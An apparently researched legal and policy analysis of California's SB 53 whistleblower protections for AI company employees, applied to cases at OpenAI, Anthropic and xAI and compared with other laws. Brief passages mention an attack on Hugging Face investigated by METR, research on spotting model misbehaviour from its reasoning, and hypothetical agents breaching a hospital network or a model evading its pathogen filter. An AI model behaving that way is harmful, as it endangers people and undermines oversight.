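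Even an unenforceable agreement can keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit might deter a whistleblower who would win in court, and that every other AI company was still free to propose similar terms after OpenAI backed down. SB 53 reduces that freedom for terms that restrict reports to the authorities, but a former employee would probably need a lawyer to explain this to her.

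A second dispute about OpenAI's contracts fits the law much better. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that its policy was never meant to bar disclosures to regulators.

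If the contracts did require the company's permission, SB 53 would prohibit that term whenever it prevented a covered employee from reporting a danger or a violation of the transparency chapter. The SEC is a federal authority, and a term that lets the company refuse permission prevents a report. New contracts also may not block a covered employee's reports of other violations, such as securities fraud.

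The waiver of federal rewards differs because it makes reporting less attractive without preventing it. SB 53 itself offers no reward. Federal securities rules may still forbid the waiver. Section 1102.5, rather than SB 53, would protect the complaint to the SEC, because section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, protects reports of violations of the transparency chapter and does not list violations of the whistleblower chapter.

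### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 insiders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who called for anonymous reporting channels in June 2024 also wanted a broader "right to warn" about AI. Kokotajlo signed their open letter less than three weeks after the Vox report. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". SB 53 has since addressed that complaint for covered employees. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that its staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

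The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first was that a company should not use agreements to forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. SB 53 partly meets this principle. A company may not cancel an engineer's shares for warning the Attorney General, but the act doesn't stop it from cancelling them for warning a journalist.

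The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 again meets this principle only in part. Large developers must run an anonymous channel and share the reports with directors, and covered employees can call the Attorney General's hotline. But the law gives former employees no clear right to use the internal channel, doesn't require anyone to verify that it is anonymous, and doesn't involve an independent organisation.

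SB 53 gives less support to the third principle, a culture of open criticism in which current and former employees may raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts. The act covers reports to regulators and probably reports to directors, because they have authority over the staff, but not disclosures to the public or outside experts. The letter's signatories accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets, whereas the act lets covered employees give them to the Attorney General.

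The fourth principle was that companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. SB 53 omits this protection, although California now has something like the confidential process that the signatories expected employees to try first. An employee whose warning goes unanswered can only report it again to someone else on the list.

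### Speaking to Congress and the public

William Saunders, another signatory, had left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had told senators that it was dedicated to rigorous safety protocols at every stage of its work.

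His old job would have made him a covered employee, but he no longer held it when he testified. A Senate subcommittee is also probably not a "federal authority" under SB 53, and his account concerned past weaknesses, not a present danger. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI punished him for testifying. A current employee who gave the same testimony would be safer relying on section 1102.5, if the testimony disclosed a violation of law.

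The employees behind the two best-known resignations of autumn 2026 took their concerns directly to the public. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the safety work was real but not enough to counter the pressure of competition.

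Anthropic disputed little of this. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although Amodei also set out a plan to keep building.

Coxon's posts fail most of the tests. A pretraining researcher is not clearly a covered employee, X is not on the list of recipients, and a warning about the whole industry is probably too general to describe a "specific and substantial danger". He had also resigned before posting, so there was no job left for Anthropic to take away. (If he has testified to a legislature since, that would raise the same doubts as Saunders's testimony.)

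The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a better test of the law because he still worked there. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He is almost certainly a covered employee. But SB 53 would not have protected him if Anthropic had fired him for the post, so his freedom to speak depended on the company tolerating it.

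David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

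Robinson was probably a covered employee until he left, since someone who writes a company's safety reports helps to assess its risks. He would have been in a good position to notice if a published report contradicted the test results, and he could have reported that to the Attorney General as a violation. But *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told NPR the "culture is broken". That is neither a violation nor a specific danger, though it may well be the most important thing an insider can describe. For SB 53 to cover his complaint, he would have had to give particulars, such as a test that the company cut short before a named launch.

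### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

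Korbak, who gives the most specific account, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator it brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a leak to the press.

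Korbak, Balesni and Wang were very probably covered employees. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and both took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's action against them would clearly count as retaliation if their reports contributed to it.

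SB 53 would not have protected Korbak for giving METR evidence of a catastrophic danger, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. METR is a private non-profit, so it is neither a federal authority nor a covered employee of OpenAI. Nor is it a public body conducting an investigation, the kind of recipient covered by section 1102.5. Korbak would have been fully protected if he had sent the same evidence to the Attorney General. Two years earlier, the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for access to this kind of independent expert.

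The researchers could have a stronger claim if they had also raised their concerns inside the company. If one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was departing from a commitment in its published framework, the law would protect that report. If the report contributed to the researcher's dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the researcher anyway for mishandling information.

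That proof could depend on how OpenAI had treated other people. The three write that they worked within the norms of the time, and they worry that conduct "considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal. If colleagues shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weak. If the company had a clear written rule and enforced it consistently, the explanation could well succeed. An outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth without seeing the messages.

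The researchers' main complaint is that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear could help the researchers win a temporary injunction under SB 53, but they would first have to identify a report that the law protects.

Outsiders have mostly appealed to OpenAI or to lawmakers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight exists. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch of AIWI takes the firings as evidence against self-regulation. His point holds even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because a company that can decide which outsiders see its safety evidence can also limit what they learn.

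### Has anyone invoked SB 53?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly sued under section 1107.1. Kim's suit is the closest to a test case, but xAI fired him too early for SB 53 to apply, so he relies on section 1102.5, section 98.6, the unfair competition law, the common-law claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, and his employment agreement.

Employees may have used the law despite the lack of lawsuits. A covered employee may have called the Attorney General's hotline or used an internal channel without the public hearing of it, and a retaliation dispute may have gone to private arbitration. If the three researchers have a claim, they probably still have until autumn 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner and until 2029 to sue under the act.

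### Results

Each result below is an interpretation of the statute's text, not a court ruling. The law did not yet apply to the disputes that began before 2026. For those, the table shows what the result would have been if the law had applied and the company had been a frontier developer.

| Dispute | Covered employee? | Protected subject? | Protected recipient? | Retaliation or silencing contract? | Would SB 53 protect the person? (a reading, not a ruling) |
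|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google, 2020 to 2021 | Probably not | No | Managers yes; the public no | Disputed | No |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, very probably | Doubtful as a danger; yes if security fell short of a published framework | Board members yes; outside researchers no | Dismissal; reason disputed | Possibly, for the memo |
| Kokotajlo and the exit agreements, OpenAI, 2024 | Unclear | Only for reports of dangers or violations | Authorities yes; the public no | Contract offered, with a threat to equity | Partly: it would protect reports to the authorities but not public criticism |
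| Complaint to the SEC, OpenAI, 2024 | Unknown, since the whistleblowers were anonymous | Contract terms fall under section 1102.5 | Yes | Alleged need for permission to report | Yes, against the permission rule, for covered employees |
| Saunders's testimony, 2024 | Not after he left | Doubtful | Doubtful | None known | Probably not |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | Yes, at least from July 2025 | Biological weapons yes; racial bias no | Yes | Dismissal; retaliation alleged | Possibly, for the weapons warnings |
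| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Possibly | No | Unclear | Dismissal; reason disputed | No |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Doubtful, and he had resigned | Probably too general | No, for his public posts | None known | No |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Probably, until he resigned | Probably too general | No, for his essay | None known | No |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes, very probably | Depends on what they reported | METR no; managers yes | Dismissal; reason disputed | Only if an internal report contributed |

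## Do whistleblower protections bring problems to light?

Nobody can yet measure SB 53's effect, because the first official summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027. In other industries, protecting employees from retaliation seems to have made workplaces safer, mainly where retaliation could cost the employer a lot and employees had help using their rights. Most of the research concerns fraud and workplace injuries, which are easier to verify than a warning about what an AI model might do.

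### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, aiming to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a US non-profit. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to reconstruct what happened and why each person spoke up.

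The table gives ranges because some information is missing. The lower figure counts every unknown case as a "no", and the higher one counts it as a "yes".

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Acted partly out of a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% |
| Had to overcome a fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
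| Had to overcome doubts that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Doubts that anyone would act on a report were about as common as fear of retaliation. SB 53 does much less to address the doubts than the fear, because the Attorney General has no deadline for handling a report and doesn't have to tell the employee what he did with it.

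Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker think the sample explains much of this low figure, because a named whistleblower makes a better news story. Money played a modest part, but only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how many more people would report if a law offered anonymity or a reward. Beri and Baker recommend both, but they rely mainly on other research and general reasoning.

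Beri and Baker acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the sample includes only people who spoke up and whose cases became known. Testing whether protection makes people speak up would also require studying employees who saw something wrong and kept quiet. Retaliation may itself make a case famous, so an ordinary whistleblower may face a lower risk than 57–67%. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

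### Does protection from retaliation work?

The best evidence comes from *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022). Between the 1970s and the 1990s, courts in many US states began to let employees sue over dismissals that violated public policy. (California employees can bring the same kind of claim alongside one under SB 53.) Because states adopted this rule at different times, the paper compares injury rates in states with and without it.

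Workplace injuries fell by 11–13% after a state adopted the rule. Injury rates in the adopting states had followed a similar trend to those in other states beforehand, and when a state adopted the rule depended largely on which cases happened to reach the judges. Both facts are evidence that the rule caused the fall. But the rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, so whistleblowing may account for only part of the effect.

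Whistleblower laws passed by state legislatures had a weaker effect. They reduced injuries by about 8% in the simplest comparison, but this estimate became less certain when Johnson and colleagues accounted for other differences between states. Laws that let employees win punitive damages, which can be very large, had a stronger effect than laws that didn't.

SB 53 looks more like the weaker laws because it has no damages clause. But if courts accept the act as evidence of a public policy favouring the reporting of catastrophic dangers, it would strengthen the older public-policy claim, which can bring punitive damages. That could be one of SB 53's more useful effects.

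Whistleblower protections may also do less at AI companies because few AI researchers belong to a union. The court-made rule cut injuries by about 20% at unionised workplaces and had no clear effect elsewhere. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them file complaints. Most AI researchers would need that help from a lawyer or a support group such as AIWI.

Johnson and colleagues measured injuries, while Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked more directly at reporting. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, which suggests that fear of retaliation had been keeping people quiet. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer who stood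 to lose $1 million in shares. For her, the closest equivalent in SB 53 is the chance of a quick injunction that restores her job or her equity.

Employees must also know that they can report. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has issued press releases about companies whose penalties exceeded a set amount. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared places where a penalty was large enough for a press release with places in the same state where none was. After a release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The 554 releases led to roughly 400 extra tips, 172 extra inspections and the discovery of 845 extra violations.

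This design also supports a causal claim, at least about the effect on tips. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the releases prevented 144 injuries as well, but their arithmetic implies that injuries fell by almost half from a low base, which seems a large effect for 400 tips.

The rise in tips lasted about six months. It came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and there was no clear rise when the news media ignored the release. California could cheaply publicise the Attorney General's hotline in the same way, though one press release would not be enough.

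### Do employees try internal channels first?

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Campaigners for better internal reporting channels cite a claim that three-quarters of the people who received these awards had first raised the matter inside their organisation.

The original figure covers only insiders who received awards. In its report on fiscal year 2021, the SEC (2022) wrote that about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew" of the violations. This group makes up about 45% of all recipients, and some of them may never have reported anything internally.

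The share also changes from year to year. Mazzella and Schulman report in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting* that it had been above 80% in the years before 2021. They estimate that about 16 of the roughly 65 insiders who received awards in 2021 went to the SEC without raising the matter internally.

Even so, the figure suggests that many AI employees will try their company's channel before they call the Attorney General, so it matters whether that channel works. The figure does not show whether internal channels usually work, because it misses many of the successes. An employee whose company fixed the problem would have had less reason to go to the SEC. The SEC can also pay a larger award to someone who reported internally first, an incentive that SB 53 does not offer.

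Some internal reports lead to action. One whistleblower received more than $37 million after persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and then report itself, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the firm that runs Anthropic's hotline. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

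This association may not mean that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But it is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a badly run company. If an AI company's directors receive no reports for a year, they should probably ask whether employees trust the channel before concluding that the company has no problems.

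The content of the reports is also a reason for caution. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and under 1% concerned accounting, even though US law had required the systems for accounting complaints. An AI company's general hotline could likewise receive hundreds of complaints about managers for each one about a dangerous model, and the people who handle them may not recognise how serious that one is.

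### Do AI employees trust their channels?

Reliable figures for AI companies seem to be lacking. AIWI surveyed insiders but gave no figures. It also concluded from interviews that many insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using an official channel.

Heese and Leonelli cite a 2023 survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. About half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. If AI researchers feel the same way, a legal right to an anonymous channel will not be enough to get them to use it. An independent survey of covered employees could ask whether they know about the channel, would use it and know anyone who has. Such a survey would be cheap, and more informative than the companies'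 descriptions of their own policies.

### Would rewards help?

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, gives successful whistleblowers 15–30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the act from 1994 to 2012. It used three appeals-court decisions that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country but not others.

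Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The government investigated cases there for 36.5% longer on average, and the share that settled rose by about 3%, so the extra lawsuits do not seem to have been mostly baseless. The decisions came from panels of randomly chosen judges, so the evidence that the decisions caused these changes is fairly convincing.

Rewards can also make up for lost income. Only 21% of the employees in these lawsuits reported no retaliation, and more than a third said the company had fired them. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues, compared with an expected reward of about $140,000. However, they inferred income from people's neighbourhoods, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move would show no loss.

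A similar reward under SB 53 would be small by industry standards. The SEC pays 10–30% of what it collects. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, which an engineer on $1 million a year earns in about 5 to 16 weeks. A covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker therefore suggest that an AI programme would need larger penalties or a larger share for the whistleblower.

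### The costs of more reporting

**Mistaken reports.** A programme open to everyone can attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). SB 53 should attract far fewer, since it pays no rewards and only covered employees can make a protected danger report. The additional OSHA tips are also fairly reassuring, because they led inspectors to hundreds of real violations.

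While the Legislature was drafting SB 53, trade groups raised the concern that whistleblowing could leak trade secrets. None of the studies above measures how often a confidential report to a regulator exposes a secret. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties. This count shows that sharing sensitive material with outsiders carries a real risk, but not how large the risk would be for reports to the Attorney General. The paper suggests precautions for outside reviewers, such as limiting what they receive and recording which files they open. The state could take the same precautions with employees' reports, which will seldom need to include a model's weights to show that a company skipped a test.

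Whistleblower protections may make people inside companies less candid. A manager who knows that any message could reach the Attorney General may stop writing down his doubts about a launch. Stubben and Welch mention a related fear that internal reports create a paper trail opponents could later demand in court. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when outsiders review a company's safety practices, but also cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers.

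Critics of rewards similarly worry that employees will go to the government without telling the company. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing, but they could not see complaints that never reached a court. Stubben and Welch found that accounting concerns made up a smaller share of internal reports after the SEC's reward programme was created in 2010, which is consistent with the critics' worry but does not prove it. The objection is weaker against SB 53 than against the SEC's programme because SB 53 pays no reward.

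### How far does research on fraud apply to AI?

A report that an AI company broke its own framework is quite similar to a report of fraud, because an investigator can check it. If an engineer says that nobody ran a required test, the investigator can ask for the results. The research on fraud should therefore be a reasonable guide to reports of framework violations.

Danger reports are harder to check because they concern something that has not happened and that experts may dispute. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and employees would report 80% of the dangerous models but also 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, they would report eight dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones, so only about one report in seven would be right. The reports could still be worth having if a check took a few days and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. But the state would need staff who could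 tell the correct reports from the mistaken ones, and a company would have reason to complain if it had to delay a launch after every report.

The workplace safety research is a closer comparison than the fraud research, because an unsafe machine, like an unsafe AI model, can be reported before it hurts anyone. But OSHA has detailed rules and can send inspectors to look at the machine. California has no comparable rules on how safe a frontier model must be, so more reports may not lead to more corrections.

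The speed of an investigation also matters. In the cases Beri and Baker studied where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, so a slow investigation could still stop some of the harm. An AI company can go from a worrying test result to a public release in weeks, so a slow investigation might not finish before the release.

Researchers will also find it harder to measure whether SB 53 works. Workplace injuries are common enough for Johnson and colleagues to detect a fall of 11–13%, but there may be no AI catastrophes to count. Researchers would have to count smaller things, such as skipped tests that companies ran after an employee complained. Companies hold most of that information, and SB 53 doesn't require them to publish it.

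## How does SB 53 compare with other laws, and could federal law override it?

A safety engineer in New York can report more kinds of danger than one in San Francisco, because New York's general whistleblower law does not require the danger to be catastrophic. However, SB 53 gives employees some advantages in court that New York's law does not. A bill in Congress would protect AI employees in every state, but it does not seem to have become law by early December 2026.

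### The main differences

The duties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follow SB 53's transparency chapter, but the Act has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed one, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. Either way, METR is wrong to list the Act among the laws that establish whistleblower protections. A New York employee who reports a breach of the Act would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies in every industry (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

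Illinois copied most of SB 53's whistleblower chapter into SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois already had a general Whistleblower Act, which the General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* strengthened from January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act violations. Each member state implements the Directive through its own law, so the details vary.

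| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Remedies for retaliation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the transparency chapter | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Temporary injunction, legal fees, probably damages | None |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific dangers; any violation of law | Supervisors; public bodies, including Congress, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | None |
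| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered employees | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency | None of its own | None |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of state or federal law | Government agencies, supervisors, senior officers, board members | Injunction, reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees | None |
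| EU Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, board members and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities, sometimes the public | Interim relief and compensation under national law | None required |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of federal law; security weaknesses | Attorney General, regulators, police, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | None |

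Employees in California can also use section 1102.5 to report a violation of any law.

### A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw

Suppose a freelance red-teamer finds that a model can help people make a pathogen despite its filter. The company plans to release the model in a month and has broken no rule. She warns the state's Attorney General, and the company ends her contract.

SB 53 would not protect a true contractor in California, but Section 740 would protect her in New York if she works for the company's business and is not an employer herself, because it treats such individual contractors as employees.

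Unlike SB 53, New York law requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would conceal the evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. If the danger comes from a release a month away, the company could dispute that it is imminent, so she would be safer emailing a supervisor first.

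In Illinois, a red-teamer's protection would depend on whether she counts as an employee. In *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*, Foley & Lardner interprets the law as excluding independent contractors. Illinois decides who is an employee with a version of the ABC test that is easier for companies to meet than California's. In California, a company must show that the work is outside its usual business. Illinois lets a company show instead that the work is done away from all its premises. A red-teamer who tests models from home could therefore be an employee in California and a contractor in Illinois.

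The EU Directive covers self-employed people, but to be protected, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act. She might well have them, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A weak filter could therefore violate the act even if it breaks no rule in California.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit a June 2026 version with extending protection to contractors, but the original Senate text already included them.

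None of the American laws clearly protects employees of outside testing firms from retaliation by the developer. The Directive gives them more protection because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

### An employee who fears 30 deaths

Now suppose an engineer responsible for containing AI agents thinks the agents could break into a hospital's network and kill up to 30 patients. The company has broken no rule. She warns her manager, who ignores her, so she writes to the Attorney General and then to a member of Congress. The company fires her.

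She is a covered employee, but SB 53 would not protect her because the danger falls below its threshold. Section 1102.5 would not help either, since she reported no violation. In New York, she would have a strong claim under section 740. Thirty possible deaths is plainly a substantial danger, she told her manager first, and the statute counts any member of Congress as a public body.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold as California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk is even narrower than the one in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, because it covers only frontier models. But Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would protect the employee's report to the Attorney General if she believed in good faith that the danger was substantial and specific. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they say that state laws mostly protect reports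 of violations and present New York as the only exception. It is less certain that the Whistleblower Act would protect her letter to Congress, because it refers to a "government or law enforcement agency", which may not include Congress.

An employee with a contract under the law of an EU country could argue that her company had failed to reduce a risk the AI Act required it to address. The EU Whistleblower Directive would not help an engineer at Google DeepMind in London with a contract under English law, because the UK has left the EU.

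If her evidence instead supported a risk of 60 deaths, SB 53 would protect her letter to the Attorney General. She might then prefer California's rules in court, because the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. New York's section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted on "grounds other than" the report, and does not set a higher standard of proof for that defence. A New York court can also make an employee pay the company's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

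Illinois's Whistleblower Act is stricter with employers in one way, because it gives a company a defence only if it acted "solely" on other grounds. If the engineer's report played even a small part in her dismissal, the company seems to lose that defence. The EU Directive goes further. Once the engineer shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other reasons.

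SB 315 leaves out SB 53's rules on proof, legal fees and injunctions, and it creates no right to sue. An Illinois engineer would therefore sue under the Whistleblower Act, which also lets the Attorney General bring a case on her behalf. SB 315 does give her an anonymous internal channel and a right to notice, which the Whistleblower Act does not.

SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting error about confidentiality. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but those reports fall under section 20. A court might correct an obvious slip, but an engineer couldn't be sure that it would.

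### Reports to the press

Illinois may protect some disclosures to journalists. SB 315 adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for good-faith disclosure of a violation of SB 315. The clause names no recipient, so METR suggests it may cover disclosures to the press and the public. A court could instead limit it to the recipients named in the rest of the section.

If METR is right, an engineer in Chicago could tell a newspaper that her company had lied about a safety test, but could not tell it about a danger that broke no rule. The clause will also cover less in its first year, because SB 315 does not require companies to publish a frontier AI framework until 2028.

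The EU Directive protects public disclosure more clearly, but with conditions. An employee can usually go public if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

Employees have less reason to go public if the authorities answer them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's Attorney General has no deadline for either. METR adds that the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, has an online tool for whistleblowers.

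### What would the federal bill do?

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senator Chris Coons's office, 2025) lists two more senators from each party as co-sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a matching bill in the House.

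The bill would protect reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or another attacker steal a model's weights or a company's technical secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security would probably have qualified without his having to argue what thieves might do with the model.

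The bill would bar companies from using an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep a whistleblower's claim out of court. SB 53 has no such rule. The bill would also stop a contract from waiving an employee's rights.

An employee would have six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from learning the important facts if that is later, with a maximum of ten years. The limit under SB 53 is probably three years.

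In their AIWI analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but propose many changes.

The bill protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Suppose an engineer warns the Attorney General about a model that helps people make pathogens. If the company has already set up a committee, it could argue that this was an appropriate response and that the law did not protect her. Gitau and colleagues say no comparable federal law has this requirement, and their first proposal is that Congress delete it. They are right to put it first, because an employee often cannot see everything the company has done.

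The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. An engineer who reported that her company had ignored its SB 53 framework would also need to show a substantial danger to be protected by the bill, or rely on section 1102.5 instead.

**Outside evaluators.** People employed by an independent testing organisation would not be covered if they report what they learn about a developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with its developer. They cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law against financial fraud protected employees of a public company's contractors. The case is only partly comparable, because those employees were suing their own employer, while an evaluator might need protection from a developer that presses her employer to take her off a project. Gitau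 and colleagues would therefore widen the definition of "employer" too.

The bill offers double back pay but does not specify whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. At that level, double back pay for one year would be about $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity.

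**Injunctions.** Unlike SB 53, the bill has no provision for restoring an employee's job while the case continues. The delay could especially harm employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country before their cases end. Gitau and colleagues propose adding injunctions to the bill and letting these employees stay and work while their complaints are pending.

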